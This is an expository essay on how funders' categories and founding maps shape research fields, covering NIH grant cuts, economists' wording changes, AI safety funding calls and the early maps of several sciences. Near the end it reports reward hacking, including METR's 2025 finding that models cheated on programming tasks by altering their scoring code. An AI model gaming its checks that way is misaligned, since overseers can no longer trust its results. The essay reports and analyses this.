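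Published totals for spending on minority health research fell by 26% in a year, from $2,612 million to $1,944 million. Among the projects that Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects that had lost both the group's name and the category. The rest had other causes, mainly projects that ended or were missing from the 2025 files for other reasons. Readers of the totals can't separate these causes, because the public record doesn't keep the projects' earlier text.

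Rewording did not always protect a project. Of the grants that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7% were listed as terminated at some point, against 4.8% of all grants. The difference remained large after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of listed words. Most of the terminated grants were later listed as possibly reinstated, but even a temporary interruption changes research. In spring 2025, NIH also ended every award in its FIRST programme, which supported university faculty. *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations* notes that NIH did so regardless of what the faculty studied. Rewriting their abstracts would not have helped, because the category applied to the programme that funded their jobs.

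One round of screening may also determine which words the next round looks for. In December 2025 NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms. A class action filed in September 2026 claims that NIH built the software from words that appeared often in the grants it terminated in 2025. Xie and colleagues have not seen the underlying database, so the claim remains unproven. If it is true, the fifth step of the chain has worked in reverse, because the results of one set of cuts are guiding the next.

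*GrantCheck* describes software that researchers built to screen the wording of grant proposals against the new policy requirements. Such tools make it easier to relabel a research programme, but not to change it.

In 2003, members of the US Congress questioned NIH grants for research on sexuality and HIV. NIH reviewed more than 250 grants and cancelled none. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed the investigators, and about half said they had since removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts, while 17% said they had dropped studies. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that relabelling was about three times as common as dropping studies. With the words removed, nobody could use keyword searches to find out whether funding for the subject had fallen.

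### How economists changed their papers

Researchers write grant summaries for funders, so changes in them may reveal little about the research. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) looked instead at 28,081 economics working papers, which economists publish before journal review. They compared US universities that depend heavily on federal money with less dependent ones, before and after lists of flagged words became public in early 2025.

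Economists also use words such as "equity" in a technical sense, so a language model judged whether each flagged word in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment. The share of papers that used a flagged word in one of these contexts fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the less dependent ones. When the researchers classify each economist by their own university rather than by the paper's whole team, the fall is 1.2 points and could be due to chance.

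The category affected economists whose own grants did not depend on it. The lists applied to grant documents, not working papers, but the fall remained when the researchers left out papers that acknowledged federal funding. They think this points to self-censorship, although economists may also have been responding to what they thought their universities expected.

Rohner and colleagues also asked whether the economists had changed their subjects or only their words. About half of the fall came from papers whose main research question was about gender, race or the environment. That could mean economists moved to other subjects, but it could also mean they kept the same questions and dropped the flagged words, because a paper was counted in this group only if its abstract contained one.

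A second test is more useful, because the language model judged each paper's topic without seeing the list. For the environment, the flagged words became less common at the more dependent universities while the topic stayed about as common, which suggests that authors relabelled their work. Only a quarter of environmental papers before 2025 had used any of the list's words in an environmental context, so authors could easily do without them.

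For gender and race, the list covered 85% of the papers. For these topics, the share of papers that used a flagged word or discussed the topic fell about as much as the share that used a flagged word. If economists had only changed their vocabulary, the first share should have fallen less. This is some evidence that they redirected their research, but the estimates are imprecise and could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues cite the study as showing that economists changed the content of their papers, which is more than these results support.

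### Funders' categories in AI safety

AI safety funders have recently started publishing their own detailed categories. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving later that year, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million. Spread evenly, that would be about $1.9 million per area, close to the size of the NIH competitions that Myers studied.

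The foundation grouped the areas under five headings: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches. The hypothetical probe from the first section would fit well under model transparency, which included monitoring a model's activations. The harm study would fit nowhere, because the call was for technical research. An applicant with a good study of harms would have had to look for another funder or describe the study as something else.

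The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners took a different approach with the Alignment Project, a research fund that opened in July 2025 with £15 million. It took many of its headings from established disciplines or theories, such as computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science, so a specialist in one of these could see which questions suited her training. Given how strongly similarity influenced the NIH applicants, this is a sensible way to bring new people into a field. It also makes relabelling easier, because a game theorist could submit the theorem she already planned to prove and add a paragraph about AI.

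Finding out which of these happened would require comparing the applicants' work before and after the calls. A list of winners by category doesn't allow this, and it omits the unsuccessful applicants, about whom Gläser and Laudel found that very little was known. Myers could follow scientists' publications for years after each competition, but the first papers from these calls are too recent for that.

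There is little sign so far that other map-makers have adopted the funders' headings. The Shallow Review redrew its tree in 2025, after Open Philanthropy's call, and the Singapore Consensus added a heading in 2026, but neither change followed the funders' headings. Some topics appear on all of these lists, but researchers used most of the terms before any funder did, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying. A funder's headings could still influence the field through the projects that receive money, even if they appear on no one else's map.

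### The renamed AI safety institutes

Governments also changed the field's label. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

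When a government renames an institute, the new name doesn't establish that the staff now do different work. The British institute now has "security" in its name, but its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, even when nobody is attacking them. That is safety research by the definition in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, so the project is evidence that some of the institute's earlier work continued.

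The statement about bias is harder to interpret. It may have ended work that the institute would otherwise have done, or excluded a subject that the institute had never given much attention. Comparing the institute's publications and job advertisements from before and after February 2025 would help to settle this. The name alone is not enough evidence. Anyone who tracked government interest in the field by counting institutes with "safety" in their names would have recorded two losses in 2025, although neither institute had closed.

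## Founding maps of cognitive science, Earth system science and other new fields

A founding map is an early diagram or list of problems that a new field came to use to describe itself. Textbooks reprint such maps for decades, but this doesn't show that the maps created their fields, because a map that caused a field's later shape can look exactly like one that accurately recorded what researchers were already doing. The same difficulty arises in proving that any description is performative, meaning that it helped bring about what it describes.

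### How to tell a cause from a record

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If journals, jobs and joint projects are older than the map, its makers were at least partly recording a field that already existed. The next thing to check is whether anyone with grants or posts to offer used the map, because it can hardly steer a field otherwise.

A comparison between topics is more informative. Suppose two topics each had ten papers a year in 1980, and a map included only one of them. If that topic has 60 papers a year by 1990 and the other has 20, the map may have caused the gap. Its makers may also have picked the more promising topic, in which case the map predicted the growth without causing it. Ruling this out requires a topic that was left off the map for reasons unrelated to its promise, much as Myers used unrelated budget limits to compare NIH applicants. None of the four histories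 below offers such a comparison. All four are also of fields that survived, and the founding maps of fields that didn't are rarely reprinted.

### The Sloan hexagon

Cognitive science studies the mind with the methods of several disciplines, and its central idea is that thinking is a kind of computation. The field's founding map is a hexagon from a 1978 report to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American research charity. The corners are psychology, linguistics, computer science (artificial intelligence in some versions), neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy.

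George Miller, a psychologist and one of the report's three editors, describes how it came about in *The cognitive revolution* (2003). By 1960 researchers at Harvard spoke of "cognitive studies" and those at Carnegie-Mellon of "information-processing psychology". Miller writes that the choice of name didn't matter until the foundation became interested in 1976 and picked "cognitive science". When he heard in 1977 that a staff member at the foundation was thinking of recommending artificial intelligence alone, he argued that the money would go on computers and that at least six disciplines were involved. The foundation was then sensitive to the charge that it had become part of the endowment of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so it welcomed a broader list.

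The committee that wrote the report met once, in Kansas City. Its members soon refused to judge one another's fields, so each summarised their own and the editors "patched together" the result. Miller calls the division into six disciplines convenient for institutions but intellectually awkward.

Six disciplines can be paired in 15 ways. The report's diagram links 11 of those pairs, each for an area of joint research that already existed, such as psycholinguistics between psychology and linguistics. The version in Bermúdez's textbook *Cognitive Science* uses unbroken lines for strong links and broken lines for weak ones. Miller regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and the other three disciplines as peripheral.

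In 1978, the hexagon mainly recorded work that was already under way, since the journal *Cognitive Science* had started a year earlier. The foundation then gave several universities grants on condition that they used the money to promote communication between disciplines. Miller says that one of the smaller grants enabled Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School to start what became cognitive neuroscience. In Miller's judgment, respectable research existed on all 15 links by 2003. He had a stake in the field, and research on many subjects grew in those 25 years, so the hexagon may not explain the growth, but his claim about Gazzaniga at least identifies a specific grant.

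Miller ranked both neuroscience and anthropology as peripheral to cognitive science. Bermúdez reports that most cognitive scientists now consider the study of the brain central to their field. Anthropology has instead become more peripheral.

### What became of the six disciplines

*What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough check on the hexagon. It examined whether the field had become interdisciplinary, with a shared framework and methods, or had stayed multidisciplinary, with several disciplines working side by side. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier study, summarises that study's four indicators.

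| Indicator | Finding |
|---|---|
| Authors in *Cognitive Science* | Most worked in psychology |
| Citations in and to the journal, 2000–2018 | Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated |
| Staff of the only four cognitive science departments that grant doctorates | Psychologists were over-represented, and the mix of other disciplines varied widely |
| 33 bachelor's programmes in North America, 2018 | Psychology courses dominated, no programme clearly required anthropology, and no single course was common to all |

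Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had failed to become a coherent whole, because its degree programmes have too little in common for a single discipline. They also concluded that psychology had largely absorbed it, because the journal looks too uniform for a field founded by six disciplines.

Later figures support the first conclusion. In *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, Abburu and Mukherjee (2024) found that, from 2012 to 2022, psychology departments supplied the first authors of 57% of articles in two leading cognitive science journals and 50% of papers at the field's main conference. The share in *Psychological Science*, a psychology journal, was 59%. A department's name is only a rough guide to what its members study, but if cognitive science had drawn evenly on its six disciplines, psychology's share in its journals and conference would have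 been much lower than in *Psychological Science*.

Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014), in *Interdisciplinarity at the journal and specialty level*, analysed three decades of references in the journal *Cognitive Science*. They found an interdisciplinary space under construction in the 1980s, an interdisciplinary orientation in the 1990s, and then a return to cognitive psychology. Miller remembers joint seminars flourishing in the early 1980s, when the Sloan programme was running, and regrets that the foundation did not follow them up. The map may have worked while it was funded, but the end of the grants can't fully explain the return to cognitive psychology, because the interdisciplinary phase continued well into the 1990s.

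### The replies to Núñez and colleagues

*Topics in Cognitive Science*, the younger of the Cognitive Science Society's two journals, published eleven replies. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) analysed that journal instead. Of its 442 contributions to special topics between 2009 and 2018, 55 (12%) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods, and 13 of the 42 topics included anthropological work.

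This picture is more hopeful, but the journal's editors deliberately recruit work from outside the mainstream. Also, the topic with the most contributions was anthropology's role in cognitive science, so some of the 55 papers discussed the problem that Núñez and colleagues had found. Bender accepts that anthropology is badly under-represented.

Her objection to citation counts is stronger. She cites a paper by Astuti and Harris in *Cognitive Science* in which more than half of the 51 sources were anthropological but only two had appeared in anthropology journals. Anthropologists often publish in books, and those who study cognition often publish in other disciplines' journals. A count that assigns each reference to its journal's field would therefore miss nearly all the anthropology in that paper.

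Alaşehir compared the wording of texts rather than their citations in *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, a doctoral thesis on interdisciplinarity in cognitive science, and found that psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science all contribute substantially and in a balanced way. Similar wording shows that texts share subjects, but not necessarily that people from different disciplines work together. The same result could come from a field made up mostly of psychologists who write about language and computation.

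Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticises the way Núñez and colleagues grouped journals. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each journal alone, joins the two whose citations are most alike, and repeats this until everything is in one tree. A journal halfway between linguistics and psychology has to join one of them first, and it will probably join psychology because there is so much psychology to cite. Enumerative hierarchies have the same problem with subjects that belong under two parents. Schunn's criticism weakens the evidence that psychology has absorbed cognitive science's journals, but it doesn't affect the counts of authors, staff or courses. He agrees that psychology has always been the most prominent discipline in the field.

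Accounts differ on whether the founders wanted a unified science. For *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019), Gentner wrote to Don Norman and Allan Collins, who had helped to found the society and the journal. Norman replied that he had "most definitely" not believed there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. Collins said he hadn't thought about it, and had only wanted a journal for theoretical exchanges between neighbouring subjects. Both were recalling events of forty years earlier, and neither had edited the Sloan report. Miller, who had edited it, still wrote in 2003 of "the original dream of a unified science". So the founders probably wanted different things, and the hexagon was compatible with their different aims because it shows which disciplines interact without showing what they should agree on.

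Schunn also thinks it may be sensible for departments to differ, because a small department can't be strong in six disciplines. If one specialises in linguistics and another in neuroscience, a funding cut to one discipline won't damage every department. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, say the criteria misrepresent a thriving field. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that the field as its founders defined it no longer exists, but not that cognitive science itself has disappeared.

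Gentner shares one of the worries and reports Richard Cooper's finding that the share of submissions to *Cognitive Science* naming AI or computer science as a field fell from 25.3% in 2002–2006 to 11.6% in 2015–2019. Psychology's share also fell, but only from 78.0% to 70.7% (authors could name several fields). Computer science was a central corner of the 1978 map, but that did not protect it, just as being on the map did not protect anthropology. Gentner suggests a simpler cause, that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't need a theory of the mind.

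Bermúdez has a different complaint, that the hexagon gives no sense of cognitive science as a single enterprise. He replaces it with a space of three dimensions: the ability under study (such as vision or memory), the technique, and the level of organisation, from molecules to the whole nervous system. These dimensions are facets, though he doesn't use the word. The hexagon puts a brain-scanning study of memory somewhere on the line between psychology and neuroscience, but his space gives it a position that doesn't depend on its authors' departments.

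### The Bretherton diagram

Earth system science treats the planet as one system in which air, oceans, ice, soils and living things affect one another. In 1983 NASA set up a committee to plan research of this kind. Researchers now call the main diagram in the committee's 1986 and 1988 reports the Bretherton diagram, after its chairman, Francis Bretherton, a former director of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

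The diagram covers changes over decades to centuries. Its boxes stand for processes, such as ocean dynamics or the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, and its arrows for what passes between them, such as heat, water or carbon dioxide. Most boxes belong to either the physical climate system or the biogeochemical cycles, which move carbon, nitrogen and other elements between living things, air, water and soil.

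A reader can trace a chain of effects through the Earth system diagram. Burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air, and the gas traps heat. The warmer climate changes how forests grow, which changes how much carbon dioxide they take up. No single discipline studies the whole chain. Because the boxes represent parts of the planet, the diagram shows an oceanographer which quantities she needs from a chemist, whereas the cognitive science hexagon shows only that two disciplines are related.

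The two groups also match two international programmes. The World Climate Research Programme, which began in 1980, studied the physical climate. The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, which began in 1987, studied the biogeochemical side and used the diagram to explain its work. The diagram was probably as much a summary of plans for these programmes as a cause of them, since the first programme is older than the diagram and scientists planned the second while Bretherton's committee was meeting. The diagram more plausibly gave the two programmes a common picture of how their subjects connected.

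The Bretherton diagram of the Earth system represents human beings with a single box, "human activities". Arrows lead out of it for carbon dioxide, pollutants and changes in land use, and the effects of a changing climate lead back in. The box leaves out population, prices and laws. This is enough for calculating next century's temperatures from a given amount of coal, which doesn't require knowing why people burn it, but not enough for working out how people will react when the temperature rises.

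In 1992 the Consortium for International Earth Science Information Network, an American organisation that handles environmental data, published a Social Process Diagram to fill the gap. It divided the box into elements such as population, economic systems, political institutions, and people's knowledge and preferences, and joined them with arrows in the same style. The new diagram never became nearly as well known as the old one, probably because its quantities are much harder to define. Carbon dioxide flows are measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for what flows from preferences to political institutions.

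Social scientists mostly worked through a separate programme, which the International Social Science Council started in 1990 and which became the International Human Dimensions Programme in 1996. The programmes shared some projects, notably one on land-use change. In 2000 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and a leading figure in the Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, proposed that human influence had become large enough to mark a new geological epoch, the Anthropocene. His proposal made the single box look even less adequate. By the end of 2015 a new body, Future Earth, had taken over the work of both programmes.

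The research remained divided after the programmes merged. In the 2017 article *Closing the Loop*, the physicist Jonathan Donges and his colleagues were still arguing that Earth system science needed to include economic, social and cultural forces on equal terms with physical and biological ones. The gap had formally lasted six years, but in practice it had lasted more than thirty.

### The materials tetrahedron

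Materials science studies how to make solids such as metals, ceramics and plastics and why they behave as they do. Its best-known diagram is a tetrahedron, a triangular pyramid whose corners are labelled structure, properties, processing and performance. The US National Research Council made it prominent in a 1989 report, *Materials Science and Engineering for the 1990s*.

A steel knife shows how the corners connect. Heating the blade and cooling it quickly (processing) changes the arrangement of its atoms (structure). This makes the steel harder (a property), so the knife stays sharp for longer (performance). The tetrahedron has six edges, one for each pair of corners, so the diagram implies that every pair matters. Drawing the hexagon required deciding which of its 15 possible links existed.

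The tetrahedron's corners are aspects of any material, so a metallurgist and a polymer chemist can both use all four. This avoids the hexagon's main weakness, because no discipline can dominate a corner or disappear from it. It also makes the tetrahedron nearly impossible to use for counting papers, since almost every paper in the field concerns at least two corners and many concern all four.

The field is much older than the diagram. In 1960 the US Defense Department's research agency began funding interdisciplinary materials laboratories, starting at Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and many metallurgy departments had changed their names before 1989. The historian Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent attributes the discipline's rise in the United States largely to this kind of sponsorship and the military and industrial needs behind it. In her account, however, linking the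 four ideas turned "materials" into a general category, so researchers could treat steel, glass and plastic as examples of one problem.

The tetrahedron is therefore better evidence that a map can help people explain an existing field to students and sponsors than that a map can found one. Materials science had funding almost thirty years before it had this map. Cognitive science got its funding and its map within a few years of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

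The tetrahedron has no corner for a material's environmental impact or for what happens to it after use. A plastic bag can do well on all four corners and still cause harm as waste. Teachers have proposed additions such as characterisation (measuring materials), computation or sustainability, but the four-cornered version remains standard.

### The five problems of 2016

The nearest thing AI safety has to a founding map is a list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It explains five problems with the example of a cleaning robot:

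- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward whenever it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the owner can't inspect every job, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
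- Distributional shift: habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The list has a clear principle of division, the point in the design where the accident starts. In the first two problems, the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right but impractical to check often. The last two come from the learning process.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, circulated an earlier map of research priorities and funded projects on them. Its headings were verification, validity, security and control, along with questions of law, ethics and economics. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covered a narrower range. It named privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as important subjects but set them aside because they weren't about accidents.

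Later maps soon changed what the field included. In 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by researchers at DeepMind, introduced simple test environments for eight problems. Four came from the 2016 list (side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift), and the other four included attackers and whether a system lets people interrupt it. A year later, DeepMind's safety team divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Assurance included interpretability, which returned transparency to the map within two years of the 2016 list.

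*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) shared two authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, with the 2016 paper. It used four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI, including defence against cyberattacks. Of the 2016 paper's topics, only distributional shift was still close to a heading, robustness, while faulty objectives had become part of alignment.

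By 2026 the five problems had met different fates:

| Problem in 2016 | Later use |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Usually part of alignment, rarely a heading |
| Reward hacking | An active topic; Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had an area for it |
| Scalable oversight | A class of its own in the 2025 taxonomy, with a changed meaning |
| Safe exploration | Mostly a topic within reinforcement learning |
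| Distributional shift | Part of robustness, which some definitions now exclude from safety |

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. It then referred to a lack of time to check work, as when an owner could tell whether the office was clean but didn't have time to look. Most researchers now use the term for overseeing answers that people couldn't judge reliably even if they had the time, as in the debate method. Someone who traced the field by its vocabulary over these ten years would miss the change.

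"Reward hacking" still means behaviour like that of the robot that switches off its camera, and there is now more evidence of it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models sometimes cheated on its programming tasks, for example by altering the code that scored them.

Distributional shift has fared worse, because most work on it counts as reliability under narrow definitions such as Silva and Oduro's. Scheming, now a prominent topic, was neither among the five problems nor on the list of subjects set aside.

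Of the eight invented works, only the debate method clearly fits the 2016 list, under scalable oversight. The misuse benchmark and the data filter concern abuse, the replication concerns transparency and the harm study concerns fairness, all of which the list excluded. The probe, the shutdown proof and the evaluation library have no obvious place, although the proof could be made to fit under a loose reading.

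The list popularized terms that researchers still use and gave people in machine learning problems they could test on ordinary systems. But Silva and Oduro counted very few safety papers even four years after the list appeared, and nearly all the growth came later. Their definition of safety excludes robustness, so their early count is lower than a 2016 reader's would have been. Even so, the growth tracked the spread of large language models much more closely than the list's publication, and many of the new topics, such as filtering what a model reads, make little sense for a cleaning robot.

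### What each map left out, and for how long

| Map | What its parts are | Main omission | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon, 1978 | Disciplines | Education | The society now lists it as a discipline, but it remains rare in the journal |
| Bretherton diagram, 1986 | Parts of the planet | The workings of society | A new diagram after six years; researchers still saw a gap in 2017 |
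| Tetrahedron, 1989 | Aspects of a material | Environmental cost and disposal | Still missing from the standard version |
| Five problems, 2016 | Causes of accidents | Transparency, misuse and fairness | Transparency back by 2018 and misuse by the early 2020s; fairness still outside narrow definitions in 2026 |

Adding a missing subject to a field's diagram is easy and often changes little. Abburu and Mukherjee note that the Cognitive Science Society now names education beside the six original disciplines, yet they found that education and anthropology were the worst represented. The Social Process Diagram in Earth system science is a similar case. In both fields, people who studied the missing subject already had their own journals, departments and meetings, and even with the new map they had no strong reason to leave these for the new field.

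Transparency soon became part of AI safety again, probably because people who cared about it already worked in the field. Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), became one of the best-known researchers on the inner workings of neural networks. Fairness had its own conferences and researchers, and most co-authorship is still within either safety or ethics. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" didn't create that separation, and it described fairness as important. But readers who remember its five problems have little reason to remember the paragraph that set aside six other subjects, including transparency and fairness.
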